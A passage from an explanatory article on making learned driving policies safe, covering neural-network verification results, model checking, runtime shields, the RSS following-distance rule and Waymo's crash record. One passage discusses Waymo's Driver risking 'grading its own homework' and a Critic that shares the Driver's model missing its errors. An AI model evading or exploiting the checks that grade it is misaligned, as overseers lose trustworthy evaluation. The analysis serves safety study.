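| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The transformers are tiny by modern standards, but their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLUs.

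The traffic sign results are the most relevant to driving. The tools proved none of the 45 properties. In all 36 problems they solved, they found a violation, meaning that a permitted change to the image altered the network's answer.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools in the main track, including the winner (once), for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123. No competitor refuted any of them, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known violations, so the benchmark is a weak test for false proofs. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that others can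 check.

Rounding also causes trouble, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, one tool reported proofs of 34 properties while two others reported counterexamples to 17, so at least one property had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample. The scoring rules allow for this because a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof.

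Some of the benchmarks extend proofs from single decisions to whole trajectories. Developers choose a set of safe states and prove that the policy's actions never lead out of it. The proof only has to cover one step from each state in the set, so a network verifier can handle it if the network includes a model of how the system moves. Three tools solved all 12 problems of this kind, proving six properties and refuting six. The systems had only two to six state variables, far fewer than are needed to describe a car in traffic.

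### Estimating how many inputs fail

A yes-or-no verification result does not distinguish a network that fails on one input in a billion from one that fails on half of them, and verification may not produce a result for a large network. Semi-formal methods estimate the violation rate, the share of inputs in the region for which the property fails.

The simplest method is to run the network on n random inputs. If none of them violates the property, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the violation rate. Each test takes much less time than a test drive because it is a single run of the network.

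Developers can combine sampling with proof. Suppose they divide the region into 1,000 equal boxes. The verifier proves the property in 990 boxes, proves that it fails everywhere in two, and runs out of time on eight. The violation rate must be between 0.2% and 1%. If 3,000 random inputs from the undecided boxes produce no violation, the upper limit falls to just above 0.2%, with 95% confidence.

Sampling can miss a small region of failures. SobolBox, another competitor in 2026, searches for violations with evenly spread samples and an optimiser. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds, although its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. SobolBox solved 157 of the ACAS Xu problems without an incorrect answer. On 21 problems involving networks that generate images of a vehicle ahead, the organisers penalised two of its answers.

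A violation rate can also differ from the failure rate on the road. Suppose a car wrongly accelerates only when it is between 30 and 30.2 metres behind a lorry. In a region from 0 to 100 metres, the violation rate is 0.2%, but if the car normally follows at 30 metres, it may enter that band on every drive. A policy with a high violation rate can also fail rarely on the road, if most of the violating inputs describe physically impossible situations.

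### Too many states

The number of states grows very quickly as a model becomes more realistic. In one of the 2022 COOL-MC experiments, an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a square grid. If the grid has n squares on each side, the agent and the two obstacles each have n² possible positions, so there are n⁶ combinations. For a 10 × 10 grid, Gross and colleagues built a chain of a million states in 52 minutes and solved it in under four minutes. They could also check an 11 × 11 grid, but the 12 × 12 grid, with almost three million states, needed more than their laptop's 8 GB of memory.

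If memory use is proportional to the number of states, eight times the memory would extend the limit only to about 15 × 15. Adding a third obstacle to the 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of states by 100.

Fixing the policy does not always shrink the problem much. The bridge policy reached 18% of the states in its MDP, but on the 10 × 10 grid the resulting Markov chain kept 93% of the states and a quarter of the transitions.

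### Choosing the property

A program checks exactly the property its user writes down, which may differ from what the user wants to know. Gross found that the bridge policy had about a one-in-a-million chance of emptying its budget, and interpreted this as conservative spending. However, the property covers only a balance of exactly zero. The policy most often chooses minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third, for a total of 4 units. After two such years, 2 of the 10 units remain, too few for a third. If the policy tries anyway, the simulator substitutes the first affordable action on its list, presumably doing nothing, and the balance stays at 2. A policy could therefore try to overspend in every budget cycle and still pass this check.

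### Errors in observation and in the model

The bridge study assumes the policy observes each bridge's true condition. Gross notes that trained inspectors can rate the same component several points apart, and that inspections often miss damage below the surface. A policy acting on a wrong rating may choose a different action from the one in the chain.

A checker can allow for some sensor imprecision. If a taxi's sensor cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, COOL-MC can permit every action the policy would take at any of those levels, then compute the best and worst outcomes. This works when the developers know which states the sensor confuses. A policy could also make up for poor observations by remembering earlier ones, but COOL-MC cannot check policies with memory.

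The transition probabilities can be wrong too. In the overtaking example, if the car meets a van on 0.4% of attempts rather than 0.2%, and abandons correspondingly fewer attempts, the crash probability doubles to about 0.0011. Small errors can also add up over time. If the model puts up to 1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes each year, the 20-year failure probability could, in the worst case, be wrong by 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percentage points, which is about five times the reported 3.55%. Gross constructed most of the bridge model's deterioration rates rather than estimating them from data, and warns readers to treat the absolute figures with caution.

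Omitting an event from the model altogether is worse. Gross introduces the study with the partial collapse of the Carola Bridge in Dresden in 2024, which came without warning. Yet in the model, an unmaintained bridge loses at most one point a year, so a bridge in excellent condition takes at least nine years to fail. The model also treats the bridges as deteriorating independently, although a flood on their shared river could damage all three. A policy with a failure probability of zero in this model could still lose a bridge to a sudden collapse, because the proof, though correct, covers only gradual deterioration.

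### Interpreting failed and passed checks

When a network verifier finds a violation, it produces a specific input that engineers can run through the real network. Unless the violation depends on rounding, this run confirms it without relying on a model of the environment. Engineers still have to decide whether the input can occur and whether the behaviour is harmful, as with the 35 ACAS Xu networks.

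A failed check of a Markov chain is harder to interpret, because the probability might be too high only in the model. But the behaviour that led to the failure can still be a property of the policy itself. For example, the bridge policy neglects maintenance when it observes a late date, and Gross argues that such behaviour may carry over to similar environments. If a checker runs out of time or memory, the result is inconclusive.

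For the property, region and model it covers, a passed check is stronger evidence than any number of successful tests. If the verifier and the arithmetic are sound, an attacker who searches the whole region will find no violation. The result applies only to the network the developers checked. If they retrain the car's network every month, they have to repeat the check each time, unless a separate component enforces the specification while the car drives.

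## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

A shield enforces the safety specification by checking each action just before the agent carries it out. The check uses a model of the environment, not the network's weights, so developers can retrain a car's network every month and keep the same shield. A shield can also protect an agent that is still learning and has no finished policy to verify.

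### Computing a shield

Suppose a car is approaching a lorry that has stopped in its lane. A small model of this situation divides the road into cells and time into steps. A state consists of the car's speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step, and the number of free cells between the car and the lorry. In each step the car accelerates by 1, holds its speed or brakes, and then moves forward by its new speed. Braking reduces the speed by 2 on a dry road but only by 1 on ice, and the environment determines which applies. If the new speed exceeds the number of free cells, the car hits the lorry.

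Working backwards as described earlier, the computation starts with a set that contains only the collision and adds the dangerous states in rounds:

1. At speed 3 with at most one free cell, braking on ice still leaves a speed of 2, so the car crashes. At speed 2 with no free cells, braking on ice leaves a speed of 1, and the car crashes too. These three states join the set.
2. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking on ice takes the car two cells forward at speed 2, which leaves no free cells. That state is already in the set, so this one joins it.
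3. At speed 3 with three free cells, the worst result of braking is speed 2 with one free cell, which is not in the set. No other state qualifies either, so the computation stops.

| Speed | No free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Dangerous (round 1) | Dangerous (round 1) | Dangerous (round 2) | Safe |
| 2 | Dangerous (round 1) | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 0 or 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

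The shield allows an action only if no response by the environment can lead to a dangerous state. When the car is at speed 2 with five free cells, the shield blocks acceleration because it would take the car to speed 3 with two free cells, which is a dangerous state. With six free cells, the shield allows the same acceleration.

According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the time this computation takes grows only in proportion to the model's size. The model can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the car's destination. Some shields therefore cover environments with billions of states, and a shield may be computable even when the best policy is not.

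Real speeds and distances vary continuously, which makes the safe region harder to compute. Krasowski and colleagues report that one very general method becomes infeasible with more than about four state variables. Methods that need less computation enclose all the states the system could reach in simple shapes, but as a result they also block some safe actions.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

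Suppose the car can choose any acceleration from −8 to +3 m/s², the shield can verify only values of −2 or below, and the policy's first choice is +1. Masking removes the unverified values beforehand, so the policy chooses from the range −8 to −2. Replacement lets the policy choose +1, then substitutes either a random verified action or a fallback such as full braking. Projection substitutes the closest verified action, which is −2.

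Masking is easy when the policy scores a short list of actions, because the program can skip the forbidden ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues know of no efficient method that works for verified sets of every shape. Projection changes the policy's choice the least, but it puts the agent at the edge of what the shield permits. The same researchers found that a few projections in a row can leave very few safe actions, and that small rounding errors sometimes left the projection with no solution.

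Replacement and projection also complicate learning. If the policy proposes an acceleration of +1 but the shield makes the car brake, the learning algorithm may credit any reward that follows to the acceleration, which never happened. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action the agent carried out. Krasowski and colleagues found that this helped with projection but hurt with replacement, perhaps because a replacement is often an action the policy would rarely choose. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened worked best with both methods.

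The benchmark compared replacement, masking and projection on balancing a pendulum and on holding a simulated drone steady against random disturbances. It used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The unshielded agents still violated the specification after training converged, while the shielded agents never did. On the drone task, replacement earned more reward on average than masking or projection. With the penalty added, replacement also earned more than the average unshielded agent.

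The tests only included disturbances within the bounded range that the researchers had used to compute the shield. The lack of violations is therefore good evidence that the software implements the proof correctly, but it doesn't show what would happen if a disturbance exceeded that range.

### Whether a shield lowers the return

A perfect shield blocks an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest possible safe region. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that such a shield does not reduce the best return a safe policy can achieve, even though it restricts what the agent can do.

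In this argument, the shield is part of the environment. A perfect shield never changes the actions of a policy that is always safe, so the best safe policy is still available. Any other policy becomes safe once the shield corrects its actions, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The highest return with the shield therefore equals the highest return among safe policies. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one, because the shield doesn't change over time.

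The theorem compares only against safe policies. In the earlier example, the best policy was to overtake despite the occasional crash. A perfect shield against all collisions would keep the car behind the lorry, where it earns no reward. This is not a loss under the theorem, because no safe policy could do better.

The paper's experiments used a simulated car with more than 40 observed values, too many to compute the safe region exactly. One approximate shield simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill, in that simulation. With this shield, the car never violated the specification while learning, in five runs on each of two tasks. A second shield, which used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than two methods without a shield.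 With either shield, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unshielded methods.

Those walls and pillars never moved, so a stationary car was always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane is not.

Shields can also speed up learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a delivery drone that had to avoid a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone was actively trying to hit the first. The shielded drone never crashed, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. According to the paper, a restrictive shield can also slow learning, because an agent can learn something useful from visiting unsafe states.

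### Shields that accept a small risk

A worst-case shield may find no safe action on a two-lane road if another driver might swerve at any moment. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays below a small threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests this with a drone that has a 5% chance per step of being pushed off course by wind. With a shield that allowed no risk, the drone had to take the long way round a building. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, at a slightly greater distance from the walls. The drone learned faster and collected more reward with these shields than with the strict shield or none.

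The assumption about later behaviour creates a trap. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of a crash over four steps, and a risky action has a 10% chance of causing one each time. At the first step, the shield permits the action, because the total risk is 10% if the agent then avoids all further risk. If nothing has gone wrong by the second step, the shield makes the same calculation and permits the action again. An agent that takes it all four times crashes with probability

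1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Every decision met the limit, but the policy as a whole exceeds it more than threefold.

Dividing the allowed risk between the steps keeps the total within the limit. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) give each step its own threshold, and the thresholds add up to no more than the total limit. If a 10% limit is split equally over four steps, each step gets 2.5%, which rules out the risky action entirely, even though taking it once would be acceptable.

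### Why no shield can permit every safe policy

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that remembering past risks is not a complete solution either. Suppose half of all drives pass through junction A and the other half through junction B. At either junction, the car can wait safely or go at once, and going at once carries a crash risk of two in a million. The limit is one crash per million drives.

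A policy that goes immediately only at junction A crashes on 0.5 × 2 = 1 drive in a million, which is acceptable. A policy that goes immediately only at junction B is also acceptable. A policy that goes immediately at both junctions crashes on two drives in a million, which exceeds the limit.

Suppose the car is at A and the policy selects going immediately. If the shield blocks this, it may be interfering with a safe policy that takes risks only at A. If the shield allows it, it has to block the same choice at B, which interferes with the safe policy that takes risks only at B. No shield can therefore enforce the limit and also leave every safe policy alone. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with this problem. The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because going immediately is then forbidden at both junctions.

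They propose several compromises. An optimistic shield adds up the risk along the current drive and assumes every other possible drive is safe. It never interferes with a safe policy, but in the example it would permit going at both A and B. A pessimistic shield assumes every other possible drive is as dangerous as it could be. It always enforces the limit, but in the example it would block the risky choice at both junctions.

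A more useful shield starts by permitting only the safest actions, then works through a log of choices the agent has proposed. It adds a choice to the permitted list only if the worst policy the expanded list would allow still meets the limit. In the example, it would permit going at whichever junction came first in the log. The list can also grow between drives, but adding choices during a drive can break the guarantee.

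The table shows results for agents trained to maximise reward with no regard for safety. Each entry gives the probability of failure and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

| Task and limit | No shield | Worst-case shield | Step-by-step shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 1.0% (79%) |
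| Drone delivery, 5% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 5.0% (26%) |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

The step-by-step shield, which judges each action on its own, had no effect in two of these cases. In the last row, it was safer than required and more permissive than the shield built from a log, but nothing guaranteed that outcome. The new shields can run at least 700 checks per second, which is fast enough for many uses, but they assume that the developers know every transition probability exactly.

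### Unknown probabilities

Developers usually have to estimate transition probabilities from data. If 1,000 trials of an action produce no crash, the simplest estimate of its crash probability is zero, and a shield that uses this estimate would allow the action any number of times.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability instead. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the 95% range for a single probability runs from zero to about 0.37%. The guarantee requires the ranges for all the model's probabilities to be right at once. If the model has 1,000 probabilities, being 95% confident that all 1,000 ranges are right raises the upper end to about 1.05%. The shield's calculation then uses the worst combination of probabilities the ranges allow.

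Giving the agent a risk budget keeps repeated risks from accumulating unchecked. The budget is the probability of failure the agent may still incur. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst-case probabilities consistent with the data. Suppose the current budget is 1% and an action leads to an icy bend with probability 10%, and otherwise to a clear road. The agent can assign 10% to the bend and nothing to the clear road, because 0.1 × 10% = 1%. If the data show only that the probability of the bend is between 5% and 20%, the agent can assign the bend at most 5%, because 0.2 × 5% = 1%.

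In the trap described above, taking the risky action once would use up the whole budget, so the shield would block it from then on. At the two junctions, the agent would have to assign its budget before finding out which junction lay ahead. Because the shield has this extra information, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can prove that, under certain conditions, it permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the ranges. Heck and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply because it covers shields that see only the current drive and the proposed action.

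They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Their shields met the safety threshold throughout. Shields based on simple estimates often missed it when samples were scarce, although their agents often earned high rewards. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. Elsewhere, caution kept rewards low until there was more data. Each test used only three runs of 15 episodes, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof.

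The samples have to cover dangerous actions as well as safe ones, so the researchers collected them in a simulator. When the developers don't know which events are possible, the method assumes that every possible event has at least a stated minimum probability, and the guarantee doesn't cover rarer hazards.

### A shield for turning left

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) describes a shield for a simulated car that had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. The car could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. The shield permitted an action only if the car could still have a more than 99.99% chance of completing the turn without a collision afterwards.

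Each policy was run 10,000 times with a pedestrian, another car, or both. The table gives the collision rate, followed by the average number of time steps to complete the turn.

| Policy | Pedestrian | Car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 42 steps | 2.18%, 27 steps | 3.62%, 42 steps |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps |
| Random permitted actions | 0%, 77 steps | 0%, 76 steps | 0%, 87 steps |
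| Shielded reinforcement learning | 0%, 17 steps | 0%, 22 steps | 0%, 28 steps |

The shield made the car slower by about half when it had to avoid only another car, and by more than a quarter when it had to avoid both a car and a pedestrian. With only a pedestrian to avoid, the shielded car was faster than the unshielded one. The random policy is a useful check because it had no collisions despite having no driving skill. The shield also made the reward easier to design. When Bouton and colleagues tried to make the unshielded car safer by raising the collision penalty to 5 points, the car stopped moving.

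By the 3/n rule, 10,000 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below 0.03%, three times the permitted 0.01%. The evidence for the 0.01% limit must therefore come from the proof, which appears to have the weakness described above. The shield applies its threshold separately in each state, so a policy could take several small risks that together exceed 0.01%.

A full model of the agent's car, the pedestrian and the other car would have had more than 20 million states. Bouton and colleagues instead computed one shield for the pedestrian and one for the other car, then permitted only the actions that both shields allowed. If the shields had no action in common, the agent's car braked hard, which was always safe in this simulation.

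### Separating desires from safety

The learned policy in that study chose accelerations directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, whose lemma on variance showed how noisy a large crash penalty makes the return, proposed a more limited role for the network. It learns only "desires", such as overtaking a lorry or letting another car merge. A conventional planner then searches for a path that fulfils the desire and satisfies hard safety constraints, so the network never controls the steering or brakes directly.

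Training can then focus on comfort and progress, which every drive provides feedback on, and no longer depends on rare crashes. Waymo's robotaxis use a related design, in which an onboard layer validates the paths a learned system generates. The difficulty is defining constraints that are strict enough to prevent crashes but loose enough to let the car drive.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which requires a car never to cause a collision for which it would be to blame. They show that a ban on all collisions would be too strict, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on every side, cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. The only way to avoid such situations is not to drive.

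If one car runs into the back of another, the blame normally lies with the car behind. RSS therefore requires the following car to leave enough room to stop if the leading car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The 2017 paper assumes the same maximum braking for both cars. A later version of the rule is more cautious. It assumes that the following car accelerates at a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min, while the leading car brakes at b_max. If the speeds of the following and leading cars are v_r and v_f, the smallest safe gap is

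d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

- During its response time, the following car covers 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s.
- It then needs 31.5² / 8 = 124.0 metres to stop.
- The leading car stops in 30² / 16 = 56.25 metres.

The gap must be at least 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.25, or about 83 metres. When it is shorter, the following car has to brake.

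Most of this distance comes from the assumption about braking. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², a gap of about 21 metres would be enough. At 30 m/s, 83 metres is nearly three seconds of driving, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set such values. That seems right, because choosing them means trading off safety against traffic flow, which cannot be settled mathematically.

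The 2017 paper proves that if a car's short-term behaviour meets a set of constraints, the car will never be to blame for an accident. A planner can therefore check each decision without predicting the rest of the drive. The paper estimates that confirming a rate of at most one death per billion hours through test driving would take about a billion hours of driving after every change to the software.

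### When the model is wrong

Suppose the car follows at exactly 83 metres, but worn tyres limit its braking to 3 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² that the model assumes. If the leading car brakes at 8 m/s², the following car hits it at almost 16 m/s (57 km/h), even though the planner followed its rule throughout and the proof contains no mistake.

Designers could assume braking of only 3 m/s², but the required gap would then grow to nearly 125 metres. Every rare condition the model covers also makes the car more cautious on ordinary days. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative shield can leave a car standing at the side of the road forever.

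Developers can compare the model with recordings and widen it until it covers everything recorded, but this cannot reveal behaviour that nobody has recorded. Krasowski and colleagues also describe monitors that check during operation whether the system's latest movements fit the model. A monitor could detect weak brakes the first time the car braked gently, if gentle braking revealed the fault. If the fault appeared only in an emergency, the warning would come too late.

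### When the sensors are wrong

A shield can allow for limited measurement errors. If the distance sensor may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the car can keep a measured gap of 88 metres instead of 83. An extra margin doesn't help if the vision system fails to detect the leading car. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that developers also need to verify the perception system and show that its errors stay within the bounds the shield is designed for.

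The RSS proof likewise covers only planning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a statistical problem, which is easier to test because developers can run new software on old recordings. They propose combining sensor systems to reduce the data needed from a billion hours to about 100,000. A reduction this large is possible only if the systems seldom fail at the same time, but fog or low sun can affect several at once.

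### When no safe action exists

A shield can keep the agent in the safe region only if the agent starts there. If an unexpected event puts it in a dangerous state, the shield may have no safe action to permit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback for such cases, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available. A fallback may well reduce the harm, but the shield's safety guarantee no longer applies.

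Such surprises are common on roads. If a car cuts in 30 metres ahead at the same speed, the gap falls from 83 metres to 30. The following car can usually restore the distance safely by braking gently, but it may be unable to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard first.

### When the specification excuses a crash

Under a rule based on blame, like the "legal safety" described earlier, that crash may not count as a violation, because the other driver cut in too close.

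Such a rule affects what the network should learn. If another driver is about to run a stop sign when our car has the right of way, slowing down early would prevent a crash, but a shield that only prevents crashes our car would be blamed for might not require it. If the designers removed the crash penalty from the reward because they expected the shield to handle safety, nothing trains the network to slow down either. The designers can keep a penalty for all crashes, or add a rule that the car must avoid any crash it can, regardless of blame. Some crashes will still be unavoidable, and their number depends on how other people drive.

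## Robotaxis on public roads

A car that combines a trained policy with a check on its actions can still crash, and only driving among other people can show how often. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis of this kind. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) in five American metropolitan areas, enough to compare their crash rate with human drivers' rate.

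### How Waymo trains its driver

Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic to practise in, and the Critic grades the driving. All three come from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part of the model combines camera, radar and lidar (laser) readings into a description of nearby objects. A second part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third part predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate it.

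Reinforcement learning takes place in the Simulator, where the Driver receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Real drives feed a slower cycle:

1. The Critic searches recordings of the fleet for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and adds them to the training data.
3. The Simulator tests the retrained Driver, and the Critic checks that the fix worked.
4. Waymo releases the new Driver once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

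The Driver therefore learns by trial and error in simulation rather than with passengers on board. The post doesn't give the reward function, so outsiders cannot check it the way Knox and colleagues checked published ones.

Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, and the Simulator adds tens of billions, far too many for people to review. Waymo warns in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate Critic reduces this risk but may not remove it, because both systems come from the same Foundation Model. If that model cannot tell a closed lane from an open one, the Critic may well grade driving into a closed lane as good driving.

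### A learned layer that checks each path

Waymo checks the Driver's proposed trajectories with what it calls an independent onboard validation layer. It describes this layer as a separate, "AI-based" system that compares every trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

The layer acts as a shield, but the shields described earlier get their guarantees from a proof about an explicit model of the environment. Waymo's layer incorporates reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", and neither post gives a formal specification, a model or a proof. When Waymo writes that its safety is "proven, not just promised", it means that it has evidence from tests and driving. A learned checker may recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also make mistakes, and their frequency can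 only be estimated statistically.

The checker's value depends heavily on whether it makes the same mistakes as the Driver. Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the bad proposal, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours. But if one dangerous proposal in ten comes from a perception error that also misleads the checker, one gets through about every 100,000 hours. Waymo's December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the Foundation Model, which suggests that the checker gets at least some of its information from the model whose plans it checks.

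### A single network from sensors to steering

Some of Waymo's competitors rely much more than it does on a single network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands. They say these systems can reason much as humans do. Some rivals also consider Waymo's detailed maps unnecessary, and Tesla uses only cameras. If these companies are right, better models and more data could get newcomers on the road much faster than Waymo, which needed 15 years of engineering.

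There is a good technical argument for this approach. In a system built from separate modules, the planner receives only what its designers chose to pass on. If the list of objects does not record where a pedestrian is looking, the planner cannot take it into account. A single network can learn to pass along whatever improves its driving, because training adjusts all its parts together. Waymo accepts much of this argument and has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, so that the data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. It too trains the Foundation Model as a whole.

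Waymo rejects driving systems that consist only of an end-to-end network. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate and that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo also objects that it is hard to understand how such systems reach decisions, which is premise 3 of the argument for guarantees. This matters for a shield, because a program that checks a path needs to know where the other vehicles and lanes are, and a network that outputs only steering commands doesn't supply this. The shield would need its own perception system, which is expensive but would make it less likely to repeat the network's errors.

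Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in strict standards that its rivals would find harder to meet. Crash rates cannot yet settle the argument. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, companies have to report crashes but not how far they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

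### The crash record

Waymo compares its record through June 2026 with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

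Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with the benchmark prediction of about 1,020. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

The benchmark comes from police records of crashes involving human-driven passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where it drives most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles (0.68 × 3.77), and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. In the airbag comparison, which uses no correction, Waymo's rate is 82% lower.

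The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on the results for individual cities. Waymo had fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco (0.67) than in Los Angeles (0.86), and its reported reductions are 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Most of the gap between those reductions comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Another criticism is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers were involved in half of all human injury crashes but covered a negligible share of the miles. The remaining drivers would have an injury crash rate of about 1.9, and Waymo's would be 64% below that. Waymo's advantage could also come from its newer cars, which are safer than old ones. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance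 claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for human drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The most important limit for what happened later in 2026 is that the comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too little on freeways to include them.

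In a partly independent check, IIHS researchers took the crash reports that several companies filed between 2021 and 2024 and removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes. Of 736 crashes, they judged that a person would have reported 22% to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate for all such crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. By city, it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

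The weak point of this method is the researchers' judgement about what people would report. If they should have counted 96 Waymo crashes instead of 64, the overall reduction would have been 52%. The study also relies on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. But it reached almost the same figure for injuries with a different method, so Waymo's choice of benchmark probably doesn't explain the whole effect. On the streets where these cars operate, they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

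### How many miles prove what

The 3/n rule shows how much driving such claims require. If some kind of crash happens independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

This equals 5% when rn is about 3, which gives the rule. The table applies the rule to the human rates above and to a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used that national rate in 2016 to calculate its well-known figure of 275 million miles.

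| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the last figure, but the rule applies only if nobody has died. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes. It reports 55 fewer crashes in this combined category than the roughly 58 expected from the benchmark, which leaves three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Any of the three could have been fatal, and there could be others, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report.

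With k events instead of none, the upper limit is the rate at which seeing k or fewer would have a probability of 5%.

| Fatal crashes among the three | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

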